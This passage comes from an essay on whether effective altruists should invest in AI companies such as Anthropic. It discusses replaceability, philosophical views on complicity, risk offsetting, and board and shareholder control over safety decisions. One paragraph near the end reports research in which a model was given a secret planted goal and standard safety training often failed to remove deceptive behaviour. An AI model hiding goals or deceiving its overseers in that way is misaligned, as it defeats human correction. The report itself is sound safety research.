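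Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted the decision, given how much good he could have done with a 350-fold return. He did not, partly because he finds it hard to identify people or projects he can trust to do more good than harm. His example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found. When it was trying to build a safe AI itself, Dai thought it should campaign for a pause. Now that it does, he worries that it focuses too much on the danger of AI having the wrong goals and is too confident about it. If giving AI the right goals turns out to be fairly easy, he fears a backlash that would make it harder to deal with other risks from AI. He had also often regretted his earlier attempts to direct resources to others, and he suspects those attempts may have done more harm than good overall.

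Dai thinks the good done per donated dollar may be close to zero. If so, no return, whether 4-fold or 350-fold, would make up for the harm. He would want earning to give by investing in Anthropic to be at least "clearly net positive", which is a stricter test than a favourable expected value. Few effective altruists are as pessimistic about donations. Most could name a charity they are confident does good, especially outside AI, and for them Dai's second argument is much weaker.

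### Choosing for everyone in the same position

When several investors rely on replaceability, each can be right that their own effect is small even though their combined effect is large. Suppose twelve like-minded investors each put $10 million into a $120 million round. If one drops out, the other eleven and a few outsiders will cover 95% of the gap, so each investor correctly concludes that their own decision adds only $0.5 million. If all twelve drop out, outsiders might supply only half of the round, in which case the group adds $60 million, or $5 million per investor. The break-even ratio is therefore 80 for an investor deciding alone and 8 for the group.

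Tallinn accepted that this is a fair criticism of his policy, which he said resembles those of Moskovitz and of the Future of Life Institute, a charity he co-founded. He put the point in terms of functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in other agents who reason the same way. For example, if two identical computer programs face the same choice, each should take into account that the other will choose as it does. Tallinn said he uses the term loosely, to mean choosing a policy for everyone relevantly like him instead of judging each act by itself, and he thought that group might include Dai.

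Dai disagreed, although his own work helped inspire theories of this kind. He said he was very confused about how to apply them in practice, and that he had turned Anthropic down based on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He suspects that human decisions are too weakly correlated for the theory to matter much. People differ in their tolerance of risk, their ethical views, their intuitions about AI safety and how far they trust others, so the group whose choices are correlated with one person's may consist of little more than copies of that person in other possible universes. The two men's own decisions support his view, since they had similar fears about AI and considered the same company but chose differently.

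A weaker version of the theory would give partial similarity partial weight. If one investor's refusal in the example makes each of the other eleven 10 percentage points more likely to refuse, that adds 1.1 expected refusals to the investor's own. If others would still replace 95% of the missing money, the donations given up and the capital withheld grow in proportion, and the ratio between them stays at 80. It falls only if the money becomes harder to replace as more investors refuse. If others would replace 90%, the 2.1 expected refusals would give up $84 million in donations to withhold $2.1 million of capital, for a ratio of 40. The ratio would fall to 8 only if the correlation were strong enough for nearly all twelve to refuse together. Another participant in the discussion doubted that even this much would follow, because people who refuse for the sake of the theory can expect only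 others who believe in it to do the same.

But the twelve investors do not need a special theory if they can talk to one another. The critic who argued with Tallinn thought the AI safety community should have agreed in 2021 not to help another developer of advanced AI get started. The community was small enough for such an agreement to be realistic. Holden Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to invest, and Tallinn had discussed his decision with Yudkowsky beforehand. An agreement would have relied on ordinary persuasion and could have covered engineers and advisers as well as investors. Withholding their help might have mattered more than withholding money, since Anthropic drew most of its early staff from the same community.

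The critic acknowledged that refusing together would have alienated Anthropic's founders, and that the community would have given up both the investment gains and any influence over the company. Refusing might also have failed to stop the company if venture firms had stepped in sooner. Still, in 2021 a few people who knew each other could at least have tested whether Anthropic could do without them. By November 2026, demand for its public offering would have fallen short of the shares on sale only if investors behind roughly 85% of the orders had withdrawn.

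## Can investing be wrong even if it changes nothing?

An ordinary investor who applied for shares in Anthropic's offering could be almost certain that the company would raise the same sum without them. Many people would still refuse to buy if they thought the company might help cause human extinction. Several philosophers have argued that a person can do wrong by taking part in something harmful that would go ahead anyway, though those who refuse may be mistakenly carrying over a feeling from cases where withholding money does some good.

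### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who would push the research along faster.

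Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, would say that George should obviously take the job, since his family gains and the research slows down. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and he traces the mistake to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. Under that idea, George has to work on weapons because a keener chemist wants the job. But opposing such weapons may be central to George's life. If he sets that opposition aside whenever other people's plans change which act produces the most happiness, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity.

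Williams argues that accusing George of being squeamish at other people's expense treats his unease as just another unpleasant feeling, while George regards it as a judgement that the work is wrong. But Williams does not think refusing is always right. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain tells a visitor called Jim that if he kills one of them, the rest will go free. Williams supposes that Jim should probably kill the captive, though he denies that the answer is obvious.

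Wei Dai was in a position like George's when he turned Anthropic down, partly to stay out of something he thought dangerous. The objection is weaker against investors who have no such commitment. It may also be weaker against investing than against taking a job, because George would spend his days on the research, whereas a shareholder can forget about the company for years.

### MacAskill's reply

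William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argues in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) that it is often ethically better to give through a well-paid but "morally controversial" career than through a harmless one that pays less. His examples include working for petrochemical or arms companies, but he excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as being a hit man or a drug dealer. He grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but thinks that many people who take a controversial job in order to donate are in a different position.

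His argument about harm covers two situations. In the first, nobody ends up worse off than if someone else had been hired. Suppose an engineer joins a petrochemical company, causes no more carbon emissions than whoever would have taken the job instead, and gives away much of her pay. Her donations help some people and her work makes nobody worse off, so everyone who understood the situation would want her to take the job.

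In other cases, taking the job changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat may harm different poor people than another trader would have. MacAskill thinks taking the job can still be the better choice if the harm is an unintended side effect and the donations do far more good. He doubts that a small net benefit is enough, as in a bombing that kills 100 civilians to save 101 others.

He gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler also ran his factories inefficiently on purpose, which a small shareholder cannot do. An investor may also struggle to meet the "nobody worse off" condition. If even a twentieth of the investment is new money for the company, and it speeds up dangerous work, everyone faces slightly more risk. The investor then has to show that the donations do far more good than the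 investment does harm.

MacAskill thinks the integrity objection fails if a person has no commitment against the work, or if the commitment rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may loathe petrochemical companies only because she wants to prevent climate change. If working for one would let her fund more prevention, her loathing gets in the way of that goal. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to fund Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

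MacAskill's reply is a good one to people who object to AI companies only because they want to prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't answer people who object to taking part. A pacifist who refuses to fight need not believe that refusing saves lives. Williams asks how far our objection to killing people is just an objection to their being killed, and he leaves the question open. MacAskill's reply works only if the two objections are the same.

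### Joining a collective project

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, bases his objection on what people do together. In *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000), a chapter of his book on complicity, he discusses the airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* (Levine) reports that about 1,000 planes and 8,000 crew took part, and that just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown. Each airman could truthfully say that he made no difference. Kutz still holds all of them accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally played a part in it. He says this accountability holds "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*).

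People can take part in this sense without sharing the group's aims. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some go into land mines. The engineer may dislike the mines and care only about doing the job well. The engineer is still complicit, because the work makes sense only as part of what the company does.

In *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (2000), Kutz is more lenient towards shareholders. He does not blame them for buying shares, but he thinks they should help pay for the company's accidents if it cannot cover the claims itself. In *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* (2014), Smith doubts that most shareholders take part in the company at all, since index funds have to hold whatever is in the index and employees often cannot choose who manages their pension. She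 argues that such people take part in the stock market, and are answerable only for what they gain from wrongdoing. Lawson (2013) would instead extend Kutz's principle to anyone who knowingly takes part in a collective harm, which could include an index-fund saver who has read the list of holdings.

Kutz's duty of repair works for an oil spill, but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Shareholders could meet such a duty only by paying for prevention in advance. His theory is also about harm a group has already done. An AI company that has not caused a catastrophe has at most imposed a risk of one, so calling its investors complicit assumes that imposing the risk is itself wrong.

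### When each contribution is tiny

Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but the torturers together cause severe pain. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly, and that the least controversial explanation is that each knowingly belongs to a group that together does great harm. On this view, an investor who puts $1 million into a $93.5 billion offering could not defend the investment by saying that the sum is too small to notice.

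A tiny effect is still different from no effect, however. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men. Each should contribute, although each man will get only a few extra drops from any one pint. But if someone arrives when the cart is already full, their pint would only make it overflow, and Parfit says they have no moral reason to add it. When an offering has more orders than shares, an extra investor is like the latecomer, because their money only replaces someone else's.

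In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, Parfit withdrew his appeal to what groups do and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought it enough for each person to consider the expected value of their own act, which often gives the same answer as appealing to what groups do. Suppose a company builds one more data centre for every $1 billion it raises. An investor's $1 million will probably change nothing, but it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the $1 billion needed for another data centre. Its expected effect is a thousandth of a data centre, the same as the average effect of each $1 million invested.

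The two are equal only if the investor cannot tell how close the company is to its next data centre and nobody else would make up the shortfall. Neither condition held for Anthropic's offering, where demand was so strong that one investor's refusal had practically no chance of leaving the company short. An expected-value argument is therefore much stronger against the people who funded Anthropic in 2022, when other investors were scarce, than against someone who applied for shares in November 2026. A critic who thinks they were equally wrong needs Kutz's principle or Parfit's earlier view.

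### Profit and consent

Even people who add nothing to a harm may have reason not to profit from it. Smith thinks shareowners who benefit from corporate wrongdoing should help put it right. That could cost an index-fund saver little. If 1% of a $100,000 pension is in an AI company whose shares rise by 40%, the gain is $400. This objection is a reason to give up the earnings from the shares, not to avoid owning them, and it applies only if the company has done something wrong.

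Consent is a harder problem because nobody has asked the 8 billion people alive whether they accept the risk of extinction from advanced AI, and future people cannot answer. Yet drivers and doctors also put others at risk, and a ban on imposing any risk without consent would rule out most of ordinary life. The people at risk from AI might also benefit from it, for example through new medicines, but they would not all want the same trade. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse.

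Shareholders also face less of the risk than the people around them. Under limited liability, someone who invests $1 million in a company can lose no more than that, even if the company causes $1 trillion of damage and cannot pay for it. In *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, Schley (2020) describes critics who think the law is wrong to protect shareholders this way. Investors would die with everyone else in an extinction, but in a smaller disaster they could sell their shares or write off the loss while the victims went uncompensated.

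### Three people with AI shares

The objections apply very differently to someone who buys into a private funding round, someone who saves in an index fund, and a donor who inherits AI shares, sells them and gives the money away. The table assumes that the company's work is dangerous.

| Objection | Buyer in a private round | Index-fund saver | Donor who sells inherited shares |
|---|---|---|---|
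| Integrity | Strong if the buyer is deeply committed to staying out of dangerous AI | Weak, unless the saver has such a commitment and could easily switch funds | None, since selling ends the involvement |
| Complicity | Strong, because the buyer chooses to fund the company's plans | Weak on Smith's view, stronger on Lawson's | Little, since the donor never chose to take part |
| Collective harm | Strong in a small round, weaker if others would replace the money | Almost nothing alone, but a large sum across all savers | None |
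| Profiting from wrongdoing | Applies to any gains the buyer keeps | Applies to a small gain | Giving the money away largely answers it |
| Risk without consent | Strong if the money speeds up the work | Very slight | None, since selling may slightly reduce the risk |

Index-fund savers are the most disputed case. Together they may own a large part of an AI company, and by Parfit's earlier reasoning, the small size of each holding does not excuse them. But he condemned only people who know what their group is doing, and many savers don't know what their fund owns. Even one critic who urges donors to sell AI shares makes an exception for index funds, comparing someone who holds them to a vegan whose post is delivered by a meat eater.

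The donor looks almost blameless, but selling the shares raises a problem. If owning them is wrong, the donor has passed the wrong on to the buyer and taken money for it. The alternatives are hardly better. A charity that received the shares would have to sell them too, or become a shareholder itself. Cancelling them would leave the other shareholders with a larger part of the company. Selling soon and giving away the proceeds is probably the best the donor can do. A donor who keeps the shares for years in the hope of a higher price has chosen to hold them, and starts to look more like an investor.

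### Oil companies and factory farms

Critics often compare AI safety donors who own AI shares with climate donors who own oil companies, or animal welfare donors who own factory farms. The comparison persuades people who already think those donors are doing wrong. MacAskill would not accept that the climate donors are doing wrong, since the petrochemical engineer in his own example is in much the same position. Factory farms are a harder case for him because 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which he co-wrote, lists factory farming among the jobs that probably do too much harm for donations to justify. It leaves oil and gas open because 80,000 Hours has not looked into them much.

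The two industries also differ in whether an owner can make up for the harm. MacAskill defends carbon offsetting by pointing out that someone who causes a tonne of carbon emissions and prevents two leaves everybody slightly better off. But a caged hen gains nothing if the farm's owner pays for better conditions for other hens.

Extinction risk is more like carbon in this respect, because everyone bears it. By the earlier estimate, $1 million of new money for an AI company raises the risk of extinction by about one in seven million. An investor who also lowered the risk by two in seven million would leave everyone safer. If the roughly $1 billion a year that the world spends on AI safety lowers the risk by one percentage point, a donation of about $14,000 would cancel out the added risk. If that spending lowers the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the donation would have to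 be about $1.4 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer, whereas a climate donor can at least measure the effect of a donation in tonnes of carbon.

Donating the profits later is a worse way to offset the risk than donating when investing, because the money may arrive too late, as it may in Tallinn's case. An investor who wanted to be sure of offsetting the risk would donate other money in advance.

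Giving the profits to global health might save more lives than are expected to be lost because of the investment, but most of the people who face the extra risk would get nothing in return. An effective altruist who only adds up lives may accept that, but someone who thinks we owe something to each person we endanger would reject it and want the money to go towards reducing the same risk.

One difference favours AI investors. Few climate donors believe that buying oil shares reduces emissions, but Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic because he hoped to promote safety. If his investment did promote safety, it is not comparable to a climate donor's oil shares.

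### How far effective altruists can accept limits

80,000 Hours is much more cautious than MacAskill was in 2013. It advises against taking a job that directly causes serious harm, even for a greater good, except in unusual circumstances. Its rough impression of the literature is that many people think such harm becomes acceptable when the benefits are about 100 times larger, though those who care mostly about consequences might settle for 10 times and stricter people might want over 1,000. If the benefits are less than 100 times the harm, 80,000 Hours suggests checking whether the harm is a means to the good, whether the victims consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. A bad answer to any of these is usually a reason to refuse the job.

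Although the advice is about jobs, an investor can apply the same test. AI investors do not use harm as a means, but the people at risk have not consented, so the benefits would have to be about 100 times the harm. The table applies this test to the earlier estimates of harm.

| Investment of $1 million | Global health donations that match the harm | Donations worth 100 times the harm |
|---|---|---|
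| Private round, if nobody else would have supplied the money | $3.4 million | $340 million |
| Private round, if others would have supplied 95% | $170,000 | $17 million |
| Listed shares, if $1 of demand adds $1 of value | $69,000 | $6.9 million |
| Listed shares, if $1 of demand adds 4 cents of value | $3,000 | $300,000 |

Even Jaan Tallinn's 260-fold return would fail the 100-times test if nobody else would have supplied his money, because it would offset only about 76 times the harm. A buyer of listed shares could pass with an ordinary gain if demand barely moves prices. Donations to AI safety might pass much more easily. If $14,000 really cancels the risk from $1 million of new capital, $1.4 million would cancel 100 times that risk. But 80,000 Hours asks for high confidence that the benefits are that large, and nobody can have that confidence about AI safety spending.

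80,000 Hours thinks even someone who cares only about consequences should accept limits like these. A harmful job can damage a whole movement's reputation, wear down a person's character and make the work more acceptable to people who will not donate. People also tend to overestimate the benefits of their plans, particularly when they stand to gain money or status. They might also be wrong about morality. In a survey 80,000 Hours cites, only 24% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only results matter.

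Effective altruism does not require that view. Its members can look for the most effective ways to help others while refusing to use certain means. MacAskill's own paper is about what people have the strongest altruistic reasons to do, and he does not claim that anyone has a duty to do it. An effective altruist could therefore turn down a private funding round because of Williams's or Kutz's objection, then look for the best use of the money elsewhere.

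An investor who refuses on principle would still have to take the consequences seriously. If refusing means $40 million less for malaria nets, then at $3,000 a life, about 13,000 people die whom the money could have saved. Williams thought the lives at stake were probably enough to change the answer for Jim, and the investor has to decide how many would be enough to change theirs.

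## Can a funder buy influence over a company's safety decisions?

Every estimate so far covers only the effects of an investor's money. Some funders also want a say in what the company does, and if they get one, their contribution might lower the overall risk even if it speeds up dangerous work. Jaan Tallinn hoped to steer the companies he backed and was disappointed. Open Philanthropy tried a more direct route in 2017, when it made a grant to OpenAI and got a seat on its board.

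### Thirty million dollars for a partnership

OpenAI, then a small nonprofit founded in 2015, approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years in general support. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

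Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week to argue for more alignment research, serious analysis of the policy problems AI might raise, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn about the field and get to know its leading researchers. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

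The announcement ended by disclosing that two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI, which would get the money. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable partners largely on its technical advisers' views, though it also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations.

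### What did OpenAI get out of it?

Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got its OpenAI board seat cheaply, because its $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) argued the opposite in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously a public endorsement from a leading funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He expected newcomers a year later to see OpenAI among those grants and assume that giving it money or labour was a good way to make AI safer.

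Some readers objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, so it had little use for an endorsement. Others pointed out that pledged money has not necessarily been received. Hoffman replied that if $30 million was a lot to OpenAI, the grant was expanding an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous.

Later figures suggest the money mattered more than the 3% implies. OpenAI spent about $32 million in 2017, so $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that year's costs. In 2024 OpenAI put total donations to the nonprofit at roughly $135 million, not $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy gave more than a fifth of the total.

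The grant's effect depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. A defender who reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would have sought investors sooner or raised more from its original donors. If so, the grant may have slowed OpenAI down by delaying its for-profit arm. A critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract major investors. Under this comparison, about $105 million from other donors would have given OpenAI a 65% chance of at least one such result, and the extra $30 million would have raised that to 74%. The defender rejected the comparison because investors also back research companies that reach smaller milestones. The increase from 65% to 74% also disappears if someone else would have supplied the $30 million.

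Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that doing so had brought benefits.

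A rough calculation shows why the bet could look attractive. If reaching advanced AI a year sooner adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, as assumed earlier, reaching it a week sooner adds about 0.02 points. If OpenAI's conduct accounted for 10 points of risk, Karnofsky would have had to reduce that risk by only one five-hundredth to offset a week's acceleration. But if the endorsement attracted enough talented staff to speed up AI development by six months, he would have had to reduce it by one twentieth, which would be difficult for one part-time director.

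### What the seat could and could not change

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019 to raise money from investors, and capped the first backers' returns at 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Karnofsky was one of its eight directors, so he could argue about the terms but could not have blocked the change alone. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times as much as Open Philanthropy had given.

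Dario Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020, as did the colleagues who founded Anthropic with him. They would have had less reason to leave if Karnofsky had won large changes on safety, though he may still have won smaller ones. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic, a competitor. Open Philanthropy, which had disclosed their engagement four years earlier, lost its seat on the board as a result.

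Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. Many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

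The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff or easily replace Microsoft's money and computers. Some defenders of the 2017 grant reply that Altman might well have stayed out, and that forecasters thought so at the time. If the dismissal failed only because the directors handled it badly, a board seat could still be worth having. Even so, a funder who wants a director to be able to stop a company should ask who would support that director.

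Board members may also know less than outsiders assume. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Karnofsky said in 2022 that he did not know whether OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, and that he had not signed one. Two years later, journalists revealed that departing staff who refused to sign had risked losing equity they had already earned.

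### Who can stop what at Anthropic

Anthropic's investors have had several kinds of access, and the amount they invested is a poor predictor of which kind they got. FTX's $500 million investment came with no voting rights. Dustin Moskovitz has had access as a board observer, a role that usually involves attending board meetings and receiving the board's papers.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, was a full director of Anthropic until 2024. He resigned because he saw a conflict between serving on the board and Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. Some critics thought his board seat was more valuable than his grantmaking, and asked what it meant for Anthropic if its directors could not comfortably support strong regulation. The loss was smaller than it looked, because the right to fill his seat was due to pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust within months.

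Anthropic created the trust to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They hold a special Class T share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so they would have to choose directors willing to do it.

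Even that majority depends on the trustees using their power. The forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October. The trust could choose four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so if the two groups had disagreed, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the tie-breaking vote.

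The trustees also receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that their directors can try to stop them. In October, loops could not say exactly when shareholders might dissolve the trust, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

Anthropic also gave its founders more voting power while it was preparing to list. The first draft of its filing gave them no special share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft created Class F, a single share that the seven founders own together. It has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

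The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote. Class A shareholders decide a vote only if most of the founders cannot agree, because the Class F share then follows the split among Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

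Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. Outside donors cannot buy these votes. According to Zvi, employees receive the shares almost entirely in proportion to the equity they pledge to charity. This probably gives effective altruists on the staff more votes than their numbers alone would, since many of them have made such pledges. Zvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

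| Position | What it can block | Whom it can appoint | What its holder can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board observer | Nothing | Nobody | Most of what the board hears |
| One director | Nothing alone, but can decide a close vote | Has one vote on the chief executive | Board papers and managers' answers |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Board decisions, if its directors vote together | A majority of the board | Advance notice of certain actions |
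| Founders (Class F) | Most matters put to shareholders | The remaining directors | Almost everything, while they run the company |
| Employees (Class E) | A few special matters, and the trust if they join the founders | Nobody in ordinary elections | What they see at work |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | Nothing, unless the founders are deadlocked | Nobody, unless the founders are deadlocked | What Anthropic publishes |
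| Business partners (Class N) | Nothing, except where the law gives them a vote | Nobody | What Anthropic publishes or its contracts require |

The trust looks like the strongest independent check, but its value depends on who the trustees are. In October they were Neil Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Zvi thinks they look like a group chosen for good governance rather than AI safety. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

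The founders' control could end. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds the Class F share for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. Public shareholders would then have real power over the seats that the trust does not fill, but replacing directors would take time because they would start serving staggered three-year terms.

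Public shareholders do have one source of influence, the right to sue, which the listing made cheaper to obtain. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who fail to do this, but normally only if they own at least 2% of the company, which in Anthropic's case would cost more than $25 billion. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, and investors can combine their holdings. Winning would be hard, because courts generally accept a decision by informed directors with no personal interest in it if any reasonable person could have made it.

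### When shareholders get their way elsewhere

Berk and van Binsbergen, who found that divestment barely affects the cost of capital, recommend that socially minded investors keep their shares and use their rights of control. In a 2015 study of this kind of pressure, the finance researchers Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li followed 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to change the environmental, social or governance practices of 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded, after a year and a half on average.

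Companies were more likely to agree to investors' requests if they cared about their reputation and could afford the change. On environmental and social issues, investors did better when they worked together. Share prices rose after successful requests but not after failed ones. This is encouraging for investors whose demands would also make the company more valuable. It is much weaker evidence that investors could persuade an AI company to delay a model that customers want, since the delay could cost the company billions of dollars.

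A shareholder with a very small stake can win a vote if larger shareholders agree. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, but won three of its 12 board seats because the biggest fund managers supported it. Engine No. 1 argued partly that Exxon's strategy was bad for shareholders. Exxon later bought another oil producer, Pioneer, for about $60 billion, so the new directors did not turn it away from oil.

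Anthropic's founders are better protected than Exxon's managers were. At Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg also has most of the votes, a 2019 proposal for an independent chair won about two-thirds of the outside shareholders' votes and still failed. Investors can have more power over a private company that still needs their goodwill. In 2017, five Uber investors with about 40% of the votes demanded that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign, and he did within a day. They had a clear financial motive, since a series of scandals threatened the value of their shares.

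An effective altruist who buys $1 million of Anthropic's listed shares should expect almost no influence over its safety decisions. Early investors had a better chance because the company needed their money and the founders knew them, but those investors would have had to agree on their demands before investing.

### How would anyone know that it had worked?

Open Philanthropy planned to review the OpenAI grant every year and to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities and/or changes in our thinking". The second criterion is easy to meet, because Karnofsky was very likely to change his mind about something over years of weekly meetings at an AI company. Open Philanthropy could have learned a good deal without OpenAI changing anything it did.

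A stricter test would require a decision that the company changed to its own disadvantage, after the funder objected, when nobody else was pushing for the same change. Outsiders rarely see enough to apply that test. Boards meet in private, and one forum member recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. She may well be right, but outsiders cannot assess those changes. The most valuable result might be something that never happened, such as a reckless release that the company quietly dropped. People who arranged a grant also have an obvious reason to think that it worked.

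Public promises are easier to observe, but it is still hard to credit them to a particular funder. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on alignment over four years, and a defender of the 2017 grant said the grant had succeeded. But Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and OpenAI's own safety researchers wanted the resources. A sceptic noted that the computing power used to train models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 level would be about 0.06% of the 2027 level. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team meant to use the computing power, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

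A funder could make its influence easier to check by setting conditions the company must meet publicly, such as letting independent testers examine each major model before release. Open Philanthropy was well placed to do this in 2017 because it was paying in yearly instalments and could have made each one depend on the results. An investor who buys shares pays everything at the start and can then only refuse to join the next funding round.

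## Is it different if the company says it puts safety first?

A funder who cannot change a company's decisions might look for a company that already makes good ones. Dustin Moskovitz reasoned roughly this way when he invested in Anthropic. If he was right, he has no harm to offset with donations, and the objections about complicity are much weaker. Anthropic's record is the best test of his reasoning.

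### The case for a careful developer

The case for a safety-focused company depends heavily on the belief that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so staying out only leaves the work to people who worry less about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) do not currently justify the risk of building it, for Anthropic or anyone else. He thinks the only viable reason to try is that someone else may do it anyway.

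Supporters add that safety research needs the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Vox in 2023 that such research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the lack of them. His colleague Evan Hubinger was then trying to build a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether standard training would remove that goal. In January 2024, Hubinger's team reported that standard safety training often failed to remove deceptive behaviour they had planted in models.

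But this kind of work requires access to a strong model, which researchers can get without owning a company that sells one. They can experiment on models that anyone can download, and companies can let outsiders study their own. Having a safety-minded company at the frontier matters most for dangers that appear only in the newest models.

Dario Amodei puts more weight on setting an example. He calls his strategy a "race to the top". He argues that if Anthropic shows a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed, customers, staff and regulators will expect the same of its rivals. He says this effect is much stronger if the company is at the frontier. This worries his critics, because a company that must stay at the frontier to do good has to keep up with its least careful competitors.

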